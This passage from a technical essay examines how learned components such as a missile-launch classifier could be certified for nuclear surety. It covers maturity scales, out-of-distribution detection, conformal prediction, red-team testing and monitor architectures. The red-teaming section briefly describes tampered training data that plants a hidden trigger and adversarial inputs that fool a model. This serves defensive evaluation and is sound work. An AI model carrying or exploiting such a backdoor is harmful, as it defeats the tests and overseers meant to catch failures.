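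According to the presentation, Sandia's five-year goal is to move toward a certification process for trusted AI. Counting from 2024, the deadline would be around 2029. The goal is worded cautiously enough that Sandia could meet it without certifying anything.

### Explanations and yes-or-no gates

Later in 2024, other Sandia researchers filled in parts of this plan. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) presents draft levels 0 to 3 for the explainability element. At level 3, developers who choose a model that people can't interpret must rigorously justify not using a simpler one. They must explain individual outputs and the model as a whole, and check those explanations. Reviewers from outside the institution must examine the work, which may not rest on any significant assumption that the model uses scientifically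 reasonable relationships in the data.

Checking the explanations is important because they only approximate what the model does. A map of the pixels that most affected the classifier's score might reassure an officer by highlighting a rocket plume, but the map could be wrong. Goode and colleagues reported that researchers put little emphasis on assessing explanations and that no agreed standards existed. They also left open whether their levels would work outside scientific machine learning.

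In *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning*, another Sandia group (Darling, Milewicz and colleagues, 2024) judged current ways of assessing a model's credibility "necessary but insufficient for certification". They found the assessments incomplete and hard for anyone but a machine-learning specialist to interpret. They plan to borrow from software testing, where engineers test small units first and then the whole system. A model would have to pass a series of yes-or-no checks, which might cover whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, how well it quantifies its uncertainty, and whether the data it receives in service have drifted from the training data.

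This is the closest Sandia's public work comes to a pass-or-fail criterion, but the poster presenting the plan contains no thresholds. Darling and colleagues would set them by multi-objective optimization, finding the best compromise among competing goals. They listed how to decide which solutions are "good enough" as an open question. The method may suit many of Sandia's applications, but it fits surety rather awkwardly, because the Department of Energy fixed the weapon's one-in-a-billion limit in advance and designers may not trade it for better performance.

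Researchers at Sandia have also worked on individual parts of the evidence. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) studied a neural network that stands in for a simulation of airflow over a wing section. They observed that evidence for such models has no standard form yet. Smith, Martinez and colleagues focused on testing and searching for vulnerabilities.

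### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) present a scale designed for AI systems from the start. Seven of them work at Sandia and two at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. They want people to trust a system as much as it deserves and no more. Assessors therefore begin by naming the user and the target task, and a system that does several jobs may need several assessments.

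The scale has five headings and four levels. At level 1, developers have given users no substantial basis for trust. At level 2 they have taken basic steps, and at level 3 they have done systematic analysis. Level 4 requires comprehensive evidence that also covers how people and the system perform together. A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for it. Steinmetz and colleagues call level 4 aspirational for most systems and say that a lower level, even level 1, is often the right target.

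They graded two systems as examples. One was ChatGPT with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements. The other was PhaseNet, a set of neural networks that detect the arrival of seismic waves in recordings from Italy.

| Heading | What level 3 requires, in brief | GPT-4 | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
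| Performance characterization | Systematic tests on the target task, with at least one measure of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | Systematic measurement of several kinds of each, and users who know when not to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Systematic study of how the system works, and users with a roughly correct picture of it | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Tests by people trying to misuse the system, known training data, and access only for trusted parties | 2 | 1 |
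| Usability | Usability tests, full training and documentation, and attention to user feedback | 3 | 1 |

GPT-4 ranked seventh in a popular public comparison of chatbots, but it got only level 2 for performance because nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear science. The only public set of nuclear science questions that Steinmetz and colleagues found contained 100 items. GPT-4 got level 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the weights private. The model could explain its answers when asked, but its explanations may not match how it produced the answers.

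PhaseNet finds only about 80% of the wave arrivals, give or take five percentage points, but it got level 3 for performance because its developers had measured this figure on the right data and estimated the uncertainty by comparing several versions of the network. A user who knows that the system misses one arrival in five can plan for it. A launch detector could also get level 3 with the same miss rate, even though that rate would be alarming.

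### A rehearsal with a reactor regulator

Civilian regulators have had little practice with AI in safety roles. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) found that nuclear plants were using AI only for tasks unrelated to safety. Argonne National Laboratory, Sandia and the NRC therefore staged a mock application. Argonne played the applicant, and Sandia supplied the evaluation method. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, September 2025) presented the results.

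The application concerned a system that purifies liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. Argonne has a working one at a test facility. The AI tool, PRO-AID, monitors the system's sensors and diagnoses faults. Engineers first calibrate a physics model of the system against data from normal operation. In service, PRO-AID compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings, and a mismatch indicates a fault. A probabilistic reasoning program then ranks the likely causes by combining the pattern of mismatches with prior estimates of how common each fault is.

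Here is a small example with invented numbers. One thermometer disagrees with the model, but the flow measurements match. The engineers believe beforehand that the thermometer has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the cold trap, where impurities solidify out of the sodium, a 0.1% chance of being clogged. A faulty thermometer would produce this pattern 90% of the time. A clogged trap would do so only 10% of the time, because it would usually disturb the flow as well. If one of the two faults has occurred, the odds in favour of the thermometer are

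(0.01 × 0.9) : (0.001 × 0.1) = 90 : 1

If the engineers had put the chance of a clogged trap at 5%, the odds would fall to 1.8 to 1. A technician who replaced the thermometer would then have more than a one-in-three chance of fixing the wrong part.

Evaluators first used the Trust Calibration Maturity Model as a checklist to decide whether the applicant's safety analysis was ready for review. They then assessed the safety of the whole system under the same five headings. For robustness, they considered whether there would be surprises in service, and for usability, whether operators might misread the output or trust it too much. Vilim and colleagues emphasized that the most accurate model does not necessarily make the safest system.

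The evaluators then sent the applicant requests for more information. Some were about method, such as how Argonne had divided its data between training and testing and how it had verified the physics-based components. Others were about behaviour, including how accuracy varies with each input and what happens when operators remove a faulty sensor. Most were about use in service, including how Argonne would set the prior probabilities and the threshold for declaring a fault, check that the stated uncertainties were right, and decide that the model needed recalibrating.

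The evaluators had no pass mark of their own, so they asked the applicant what performance the tool must achieve before deployment. Vilim and colleagues left this for future work and recommended deriving the required accuracy from the AI's effect on the safety of the system.

They also concluded that knowing the criteria in advance would help applicants prepare more thoroughly, and that a maturity scale could serve as a readiness checklist. They advised both developers and evaluators to pay close attention to how people will use the system after deployment. In discussing its dealings with industry, an NRC working group made the related observation that, without guidance, applicants and evaluators both have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

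Vilim and colleagues expected to publish a full report in early 2026. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a session on a draft of the report for March 12, 2026. The NRC's overview of its preparations for AI, updated in November 2026, does not mention a final version. A 2024 assessment of the NRC's regulations and more than 500 guides found that the existing framework is generally sufficient for AI, although some areas may need more guidance, and the overview repeats this finding.

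### How far the exercise carries over to weapons

The exercise showed that a regulator can review an AI application in an orderly way, but this application was unusually easy to review. Its core was a physics model, which reviewers can compare with known laws and whose code they can check by familiar methods. If the model disagrees with the sensors, the mismatch has a physical meaning. The tool also works from a diagram of the purification system, so it only has to consider faults in a known set of components and sensors. The launch classifier, by contrast, has no equations that describe what a launch should look like, so its developers would have nothing to show a reviewer who asked how its physics-based components had been verified. They also have no complete list of the things that might fool it.

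The stakes and setting also differed. The presenters described sodium purification as significant for safety, but its operators can normally check a diagnosis by inspecting the equipment, while officers receiving a launch warning can't inspect the missile. The evaluators asked about data poisoning and tampering, but nuclear surety also covers deliberate misuse by insiders and the requirement that weapons work when ordered, which the rehearsal wasn't meant to address. Because the application was a mock one, nobody had to decide whether to approve it.

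Other civilian work involves systems more like the classifier. An NRC report describes the development and evaluation of an anomaly detector trained on sensor readings from normal operation, but it sets no regulatory guidance. An international group under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency worked through a mock safety case for AI that detects anomalies in plant data. The American Nuclear Society reports that the group suggested keeping such a system within the conditions it was trained on and having someone independent verify its data. The group also concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with more serious safety consequences.

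The NRC has also been exploring how to decide how much scrutiny a monitoring system needs. In slides from May 2026, it listed four factors: how much the monitored component matters to risk, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what would happen if it failed, and how proven the technology is. The Air Force's software rules already vary scrutiny according to what a component can do to a critical signal. It would be useful for them to also consider how proven the technology is, since a learned component would then get more scrutiny even in a modest role.

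### Grading the launch classifier

Applying the Trust Calibration Maturity Model to the launch-flagging classifier requires evidence, so suppose the classifier is a prototype that has detected all 3,000 launches in a set of peacetime recordings. Its engineers have calculated an upper bound on its miss rate and measured how cloud cover and sensor noise affect the classifier. They have also covered parts of a few images to see how the score changes. They know where all the training data came from and keep everything on a secure network. The only display is the one they use themselves. The grades below are rough and assume the user is an officer who has to recognize an attack.

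| Heading | Level | What is missing for level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | Systematic tests on launches as they would look in an attack |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | Measurements for other conditions, such as new missile types, and advice to officers on when to disregard the classifier |
| Transparency | 2 | A systematic study of what the classifier responds to |
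| Safety and security | 2 | A team that tries to fool or sabotage it |
| Usability | 1 | A display for officers, a manual, training and usability tests |

The grade for performance depends on how the examiner words the target task. If the task were to flag peacetime launches, such as those of space rockets, the same evidence would probably earn level 3. Developers have an incentive to choose the narrower wording, so the examiner should settle it before grading begins. Steinmetz and colleagues admit that their criteria are partly subjective because they wrote them for many kinds of system. Another assessor might well change one or two of these levels.

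### What a high grade is worth

A grade in such a table puts no limit on the failure rate, which is a problem for certification. Suppose a rival classifier took the same tests and detected only 2,700 of the 3,000 launches. It misses one launch in ten, whereas the 3/n rule puts the first classifier's miss rate below one in 1,000 for launches like those in the recordings. Both would get the same grade for performance, because their developers know equally well how they perform. A grade can even rise when engineers discover a flaw. If they found that a classifier missed half of all launches through thick cloud, they would have better evidence about bias than before.

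In principle, someone could turn grades into probabilities by recording how often models at each level later failed. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, reducing the chance of an inadequate model to one in a million would take about a million successful predecessors.

Oberkampf and colleagues wrote that their maturity scale does not assess whether a simulation's predictions meet the requirements of an application. They recommend a second pass through the table to set a required level for each element. In their example, a project needs level 3 for uncertainty quantification but has level 0. It is two levels short on solution verification, and its code verification is already good enough. A manager can use these gaps to decide where to spend money next. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, also describe comparing achieved and desired levels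 as a way to set priorities, and they insist that any discussion of the grades include the supporting evidence.

This is a good reply to the objection, and the classifier's table supports it. An examiner who saw only the perfect record on 3,000 launches might be impressed. The table would show that nobody has tested the classifier on an attack or tried to fool it, and either gap could justify sending the package back without any estimate of the failure rate. Used this way, a maturity scale works like the readiness check in the sodium exercise. A low grade gives the examiner a reason to stop, but a high grade doesn't replace the numerical estimates, which could come from a risk model like the one in which the classifier was allowed one false alarm in ten years.

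But the table shows only the gaps that its headings cover. Because assessors grade one system for one task, they could easily miss that the classifier and its backup were trained on the same simulated launches. They could also give high grades to a classifier that would mistake a military training tape for a real attack.

Someone also has to choose the required levels. Oberkampf and colleagues link certification to level 3, while Steinmetz and colleagues leave the choice to developers and users. Oberkampf and colleagues found that assessments are more objective when graders pay little attention to what the project needs. For the classifier, surety officials would therefore set the required levels, and a team independent of the developer would assign the grades.

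## Tests on unfamiliar and hostile inputs

The two most worrying gaps in the launch classifier's grades were that nobody had tested it on launches as they would look in an attack, and that nobody had tried to fool it. Both gaps concern out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data engineers used to train and test a component. A warning system is most likely to receive such inputs during an attack, so an examiner would need some evidence of how the classifier handles them.

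Engineers outside the nuclear field have the same problem. A National Academies committee studied systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. Its report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), notes that the best image classifier it cites labels 97.0% of pictures correctly on a standard test, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap by themselves. Designers have to build a safe system around a component that makes mistakes, and it would help if the component could detect inputs it can't handle reliably.

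### Why abnormal environments are easier

Weapon designers already deal with conditions they cannot fully predict. In a fire, for example, a warhead's weaklinks disable it before the stronglinks can fail. Designers do not need to know what started the fire or which fuel is burning, because every fire acts on the weaklinks through heat, and designers can measure beforehand how much heat makes a weaklink fail.

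The one-in-a-million limit on premature detonation in abnormal environments applies once an accident has already happened. A similar rule for an image classifier would list the credible kinds of unfamiliar image, such as a new missile's exhaust or the output of a failing sensor, and limit the chance of a dangerous answer when each kind appears.

The comparison with fire fails because unfamiliar images share no measurable quantity equivalent to temperature. Nothing in the classifier's arithmetic pushes its score toward a harmless value as the images get stranger, and a launch detector has no harmless value anyway. Unlike a fire, an enemy who designs missiles can also study what the detector responds to.

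The nearest equivalent of a weaklink would be a novelty detector, a second program that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the component to process reliably. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for every learned component. But testing a detector only shows how it handles the kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers thought to include, whereas an engineer who heats a hundred weaklinks learns how the next one will behave in a fire, whatever its cause.

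A few readable lines of ordinary code can reject an image that is blank, has the wrong number of pixels or contains brightness values that the sensor cannot produce. Reviewers can check those lines as they would check the ten-line arming example. These checks do not catch images that are physically possible but new.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest check is to compare the training images as a group with images from the sensor in service. Suppose 5% of the training images show more than a certain amount of glare. In a random sample of 1,000 new images, about 50 should do so, and the count would seldom fall outside 36 to 64 by chance. If 80 of them show that much glare, conditions have probably changed. Engineers can choose how often such a test gives a false alarm when nothing has changed, as long as they sample the images independently. But the test only detects changes in features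 that someone chose to measure, and only when those changes affect many images, so it would miss one bizarre image among the 1,000.

The National Academies give three reasons why data in service may differ from the training data: the training set had gaps, engineers built it from simulations, or cases that used to be rare have become common. The launch classifier could face all three problems at once in an attack. The attack might involve missiles that no one had recorded, much of the relevant training data would have come from simulations, and many launches would suddenly appear in the sensor's view.

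Engineers can give each image a novelty score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 ways of computing this score. Some treat a low-confidence classifier output as a sign of unfamiliarity, which for the launch classifier would mean flagging outputs near 0.5. These methods fail when the classifier is confident but wrong.

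Other methods measure how far the network's internal values are from their usual ones. Suppose one of the launch classifier's 100 units typically varies by 0.2 between ordinary images and another by only 0.02. A difference of 0.1 from the average would be unremarkable in the first unit but five times the usual variation in the second. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of this kind, scales each difference by the usual variation and accounts for units that tend to vary together.

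Engineers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and they can confirm that figure on familiar images held back from training. This test doesn't measure how many unfamiliar images the detector will wrongly accept as familiar. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If a new object differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent both identically, and no distance measure can then separate them. For instance, a classifier that had learned to respond to a hot, growing spot might not distinguish a burning oil well from a missile launch.

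Developers can also train a model to give unsure answers to sample outliers. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, refined this technique. Earlier versions taught the model to assign equal probability to every category for an outlier. Wan and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, since a school bus is not a truck but resembles a truck more than it resembles a cat. On three standard image collections, preserving such resemblances lowered the share of missed unfamiliar images by 0.6 to 9.1 percentage points. The approach assumes that the sample outliers resemble the ones that will turn up later. The National Academies also observe that collecting novel inputs is paradoxical, because engineers who have them will usually want to train the component to handle them, after which they are no longer novel.

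Another approach is to train several models and see whether they agree. Five copies of the launch classifier, trained from different random starting weights, might all score a familiar launch between 0.97 and 0.99, but score an unfamiliar image at 0.95, 0.70, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The idea is that the training data determine the scores for familiar images, while the scores for unfamiliar ones depend partly on chance. The National Academies recommend such groups of models, or Bayesian methods, for estimating the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. However, models can agree and still be wrong. The National Academies describe a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by whether there was snow in the background. Five models that did this could all classify a dog in the snow as a bear.

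### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the method with the strongest mathematical guarantee. It returns a set of possible labels instead of one, and the true label is in the set with a probability the engineers choose, such as 99%. It works with any classifier, because a poor one produces larger sets.

For the launch classifier, engineers could start with 999 images of launches that they did not use in training. They run the classifier on all of them, rank the scores from lowest to highest and note the tenth lowest, which might be 0.31. From then on, they keep "launch" in the set for any image that scores at least 0.31. If a new launch image is just like the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cutoff only if it takes one of the lowest ten, and the chance of that is

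10/1,000 = 1%

The engineers then do the same with images that show no launch. Suppose the resulting rule keeps "no launch" in the set for scores up to 0.40. An image that scores 0.9 gets the single label "launch", and one that scores 0.35 gets both labels, so the officers know that the classifier's result is inconclusive.

Because launches are so rare, engineers need a separate cutoff for each label, just as they need separate limits on missed launches and false alarms. Even then, a 99% chance of keeping the correct label is too low for launch warning. It could let 1% of ordinary images lose the label "no launch", which at one image per second would mean a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can ask for a higher probability, but keeping the chance of a missed launch to one in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration launches. The probability is also an average over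 possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can do worse.

The guarantee depends on the new image and the calibration images being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Launches in an attack would violate this condition if they looked different from peacetime launches. The National Academies say that engineers need to calibrate uncertainty estimates to conditions after deployment, which they can do continuously if they soon learn what actually happened. For example, a self-driving car's sensors can show within seconds where a pedestrian went. Engineers could recalibrate the launch classifier after each space launch, but they would have no attacks to learn from.

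Engineers can use the same ranking method to set a novelty detector's threshold. That would guarantee a limit on how many familiar images the detector flags, but again not on how many unfamiliar ones it misses.

### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn, from familiar examples alone, to recognize unfamiliar inputs in every possible case. By their definition, an algorithm learns to do this if its error approaches the lowest that the chosen type of model can achieve as the number of examples grows.

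One reason is that a familiar source and an unfamiliar one can produce the same image. The best response then depends on how common the unfamiliar source is, and the training data contain no information about that. A training tape like the one in 1979 is an extreme example.

Fang and colleagues found that learning can be impossible even without overlap. For fully connected networks like the launch classifier, they proved that a detector is learnable in the no-overlap case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The classifier meets this condition, with about 10^9864 possible images, but a detector that is learnable in this sense may still need far more examples than anyone could collect. Fang and colleagues advised against expecting any single algorithm to work everywhere, but they found that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject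 and style. Fang, Li and colleagues extended this work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proving similar impossibility results for another common measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relaxed the definition of learnability to allow for no fixed limit on the number of training examples needed. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is at least some known distance from all the familiar ones. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within that distance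 of a training example.

Such a detector would never accept an unfamiliar input, which is the sort of guarantee that surety requires. But it would also reject familiar inputs until it had enough examples to cover them, and covering images of 4,096 pixels could take an enormous number. Someone would also have to justify the distance from known examples at which an input counts as unfamiliar. For launch warning, that would mean knowing how much a missile nobody has seen must differ from the ones in the archive.

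### Benchmark results

Theory does not rule out detectors that work in particular settings, so researchers compare detectors on collections of photographs. They usually measure the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar ones.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built an unusually hard test from ImageNet, a collection of images that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. Other researchers had rechecked 50,000 of the images and failed to place 2,597 in any category. Trained annotators re-examined these for Rozumnyi and colleagues and confirmed that 655 showed something outside all 1,000 categories, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labeled "electric ray". They found that another 962 did belong to a category, but even with reference material and AI assistance, they could not tell whether the remaining 980 did.

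Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of the 655 images. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best combination missed 64.4%, and the weakest classifier missed 80.2% even with its best detector. One of the best classifiers had a miss rate 3.8 times as high on these images as on an older collection called NINCO, which implies that it missed roughly a fifth of the NINCO images.

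A different detector, which compares images with written descriptions, did much worse on NINCO, where *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a miss rate of 60.9%. In tests on two collections of small pictures, the same detector missed 37.3% of the CIFAR-100 pictures when CIFAR-10 was the familiar collection, and 60.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures when the roles were swapped. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that several existing detectors are strongly biased toward particular datasets. An examiner should therefore be wary of a detector whose developer reports results from a single test.

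None of these collections contains infrared images of missiles, and unfamiliar missile types might be easier or harder for a launch detector to spot. Engineers could partly test this by leaving one known missile type out of the training data, checking whether the detector flags it, and repeating this for each type. The National Academies recommend holding back known examples in this way. But the strength of the evidence depends on the number of types tested, not the number of images. If the detector flagged all 20 types in such a test, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 15% on the share of new types it misses, but only if future types were like a random draw from the same population. The National Academies warn that engineers cannot check that assumption before deployment.

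### What a good detector would leave

A detector that missed only 5% of unfamiliar images would be far better than any that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on their collection. Suppose the launch classifier had such a detector, set to flag 5% of ordinary images, and that one image in 1,000 was unfamiliar. In 100,000 images, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and miss 5. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary images.

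| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary images | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The detector misses five unfamiliar images. Of its 5,090 flags, 4,995 are on ordinary images, so about 98% are false alarms. At one image per second, the officers would get a flag about every 20 seconds. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce flags, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar images.

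The detector may still be worth having. If the classifier gets half of all unfamiliar images wrong, it makes 50 such errors in 100,000 images. This detector would leave only two or three of them unflagged, or about one in 40,000 images. A detector that missed 51% of unfamiliar images would leave about 25. The benefit depends on what happens to the flagged images, some of which will be ordinary launches that the classifier had identified correctly.

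### Sandia's test procedure

A detector's miss rate is only one of the things an examiner would want to know. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), all at Sandia, describe a procedure for examining a whole system that contains a learned component. They intend it for high-consequence uses in general. It adapts red teaming, in which a group of testers plays the part of an adversary, and has eight steps:

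1. Agree on the goal of the assessment, its scope and the adversaries to consider.
2. Assemble a team that includes machine-learning specialists and is independent of the developers and the users.
3. Gather documents, interview the developers and search public sources.
4. Find every place where someone or something could affect the component.
5. Identify weaknesses and plan how to test them.
6. Carry out the attacks and performance tests.
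7. Work out what the results mean for the system's purpose.
8. Report the findings and recommend fixes.

The team looks for security weaknesses in the surrounding files and data connections, gaps in the component's performance, and vulnerability to attacks on the model itself. Assessing these together makes sense, because an intruder who can replace the weights file or change an alarm threshold may not need a clever attack on the model.

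The performance assessment is meant to establish whether the component works as intended, whether it is robust enough for the situations it will encounter in service, whether its developers understand and document its limits and the ways it fails, and whether they followed best practices. The team compares the training data with field data and, if possible, retrains the model itself. Smith and colleagues think the assessment cannot be completed satisfactorily without the training and evaluation data, which a commercial supplier might refuse to share.

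Retraining might also serve the same purpose as the Air Force's bit-for-bit check of rebuilt software. Smith and colleagues want developers to record their random seeds so that others can reproduce the model's results. If retraining gave exactly the same weights, which can be difficult on different hardware, reviewers could show that the delivered classifier came from the stated data, though not that the data were sound.

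Hostile inputs need separate tests because an adversary does not choose them at random. A classifier might fail on only one image in a billion, but an adversary who could find that image would use it every time, so a low average error rate offers little protection. Someone who tampers with the training data may also make the model misbehave only when a certain feature appears, and such a model can do well on every ordinary test. Smith and colleagues report that proposed defences have had limited success. According to the National Academies, accuracy under attack on a well-established benchmark has not risen much above 70%. A red team's failure to fool the classifier is encouraging, but another team with more time might succeed.

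At the end, the assessors can use a rubric to rate the risk from the model's performance as high, medium or low under four headings.

| Heading | High risk, in brief | Low risk, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Representative datasets | Data are missing, undocumented or unlike what the component will receive in service | Experts have reviewed the data, which match what the component should receive |
| Model evaluation | The measure of success does not fit the mission, or nobody can reproduce the results | The conditions of use are well understood, the criteria are clear and the results are reproducible |
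| Deployed model evaluation | Nobody monitors changes in the data or surroundings | Engineers compare new data with their training assumptions and can update the model |
| Model trust | No explanations, uncertainty estimates or defences against attack | Experts have verified the explanations, outputs carry a measure of uncertainty, and defences are in place |

The rubric contains no numbers, so it can't be used to decide whether a detector that misses 5% of unfamiliar images is good enough. It would still be hard to justify a low risk rating for the launch classifier. Nobody can show that its training data match an attack, so an honest assessor would probably rate the datasets as high risk for that purpose. The classifier might get a medium rating for model evaluation, because that rating allows for cases where changing conditions make representative data hard to obtain.

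The National Academies also want engineers to keep collecting the new kinds of cases a system encounters, retraining the component on them and testing it again. This is a sensible way to prepare a self-driving car for a new kind of vehicle, but it conflicts with the nuclear surety rules, because each round of retraining would probably mean certifying and testing the component afresh. Officials would have to choose between a classifier certified for last year's missiles and a newer one with less evidence behind it.

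## Advisory-only use and experiments on human reliance

Officials could restrict a classifier to advisory-only use, in which it may inform officers but may not trigger or enable any step toward a launch. This would limit the harm a learned component can do by itself when it is wrong, making it easier to choose between last year's certified classifier and a newer one. The restriction works only if the component has no other way to affect a weapon and the officers are still willing to disagree with it.

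### Keeping the certified part small

Advisory-only use is most attractive to software reviewers, whose cross-check gets harder as a program grows. The ten-line arming check has eight cases, while a program with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million.

If the classifier stays outside the arming software, that software remains small enough to read. Engineers could then retrain the classifier for a new missile type without reopening the arming software's review. They would still need to test the retrained classifier, but against the looser limits that suit a warning aid.

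### Four conditions a reviewer could check

It is easy to call a component advisory in a policy document and much harder to make sure that it stays so. The public surety rules contain no list of conditions for this, but four follow fairly directly from the rules on critical signals and from Lin's criteria for less risky uses of AI:

- No electrical or data path leads from the component to a critical function.
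- The operator sees other sources of information that do not depend on the component.
- The mission is still possible if the component fails or someone switches it off.
- No procedure makes the component's output a precondition for action.

The classifier could fully meet the condition about paths. It would run on its own computer, because sharing memory with critical software would bring it under the most demanding review. It would receive a copy of the sensor data through a one-way link, so it could not alter the images everyone else receives. Its flag would appear on a display with no connection to any launch system. Reviewers could confirm all this by tracing the cables and reading the conventional software at each end, without knowing anything about the weights.

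Independent sources are harder to provide. Officers could look at the raw infrared images, but these come from the same satellite as the classifier's input, so a faulty sensor or a stray training tape would mislead both the officers and the classifier. Radar is a better check, but a ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it climbs above the horizon, so for the first few minutes the officers might have only the infrared image and the classifier's flag.

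The classifier must also not hide anything. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. Software of this kind is giving advice if it labels a track as probably false and leaves it on the screen, but it is making the decision itself if it removes the track. Officers would then have no chance to question its judgment, because they would not see the track.

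An examiner could check that officers can carry out the mission without the classifier by having it switched off on randomly chosen shifts. If officers working without it caught all of 300 simulated launches, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, for launches like those. These shifts would also keep officers in practice at reading raw images. If they always worked with the classifier, they might lose that skill and be unable to take over when it failed.

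Reviewers can look for triggers and gates in the written procedures. A rule that officers must report every flag within a minute makes the flag a trigger, and a rule that they may not report a launch without a flag makes it a gate. Unwritten rules can have the same effect. If officers expect punishment for wrongly overruling the classifier but not for wrongly following it, few will overrule it. Exercise records would show this. If the classifier was wrong in 50 exercises and officers followed it every time, its output is a precondition in practice, even if no written rule makes it one.

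The false alarm of 1983 shows why officers need this freedom. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, concluded the alert was false and reported a system malfunction instead of an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center says the usual lesson is to keep humans in the loop, leave room for verification and protect the interval between an alert and any action. It adds that every structural trend in military AI now works against that lesson.

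### Monitors that can override a learned component

Advisory-only use gives up whatever a learned component could achieve by acting directly. Aerospace engineers have a design, the Simplex architecture, that gives up less. An unverified component controls the system most of the time, and a simple, verified monitor hands control to a verified fallback if the system nears the edge of its safe range.

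Suppose a learned vision system drives a cart that moves weapon containers around a storage site. This is an invented example. A separate laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor applies the brakes if that distance falls to

v × t + v²/(2a)

v is the cart's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is how quickly they slow the cart. At 2 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 1 + 2 = 3 metres to stop. A reviewer can read this rule in a few lines and test the laser and the brakes. The cart will then stop before it hits a stationary obstacle in the laser's view, however badly the vision system drives.

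The argument works because a stopped cart is safe. The monitor can detect when to stop, the brakes can stop the cart in time, and the cart can stay stopped for as long as necessary.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, apply the same pattern to larger systems. They work at MSBAI, a company that builds automation for engineering and space operations. In their system, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated calculation, usually of the physics, has the final say. From guidance and research on nuclear power, aviation and space, they derive five requirements for AI in safety-critical operation:

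- A validated reference makes the decision.
- An independent check examines every consequential action as the system runs.
- The system explicitly handles uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.
- A human keeps the authority to override it.
- Its developers document its whole lifecycle.

They do not accept a model's own confidence as a substitute for the reference or the independent check.

In a test of 100 cases, the company's workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that ran to completion on unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1% to 74%. The 26 failures probably wasted little more than computer time. An engineer can throw away a bad simulation, so a safe fallback is easy to define. Grosvenor and colleagues are more cautious about the extension to reactor control, which needs several mechanisms that are still research targets.

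Launch warning has no validated reference that could make the decision. A physics program could catch some errors by checking whether a track's speed and acceleration fit a real missile, but it could not distinguish a space launch from an attack when the two look alike at first.

### Is there a safe state for a warning system?

A monitor for the classifier would also need a safe fallback. Neither of the classifier's two normal outputs is safe in every case, but the monitor could instead report the classifier as unavailable.

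| Fallback output | If there is no attack | If there is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| "No launch" | Correct | Officers may notice the attack late or not at all |
| "Launch" | A false alarm | The warning gets through |
| "Classifier unavailable" | Officers rely on the raw images and radar | Officers do the same, with less help and little time |

If officials had to choose between the first two, the better default would depend on the chance p of a real attack at that moment. Let M be the harm from missing an attack and F the harm from a false alarm. Silence is the better default only if

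p/(1 − p) < F/M

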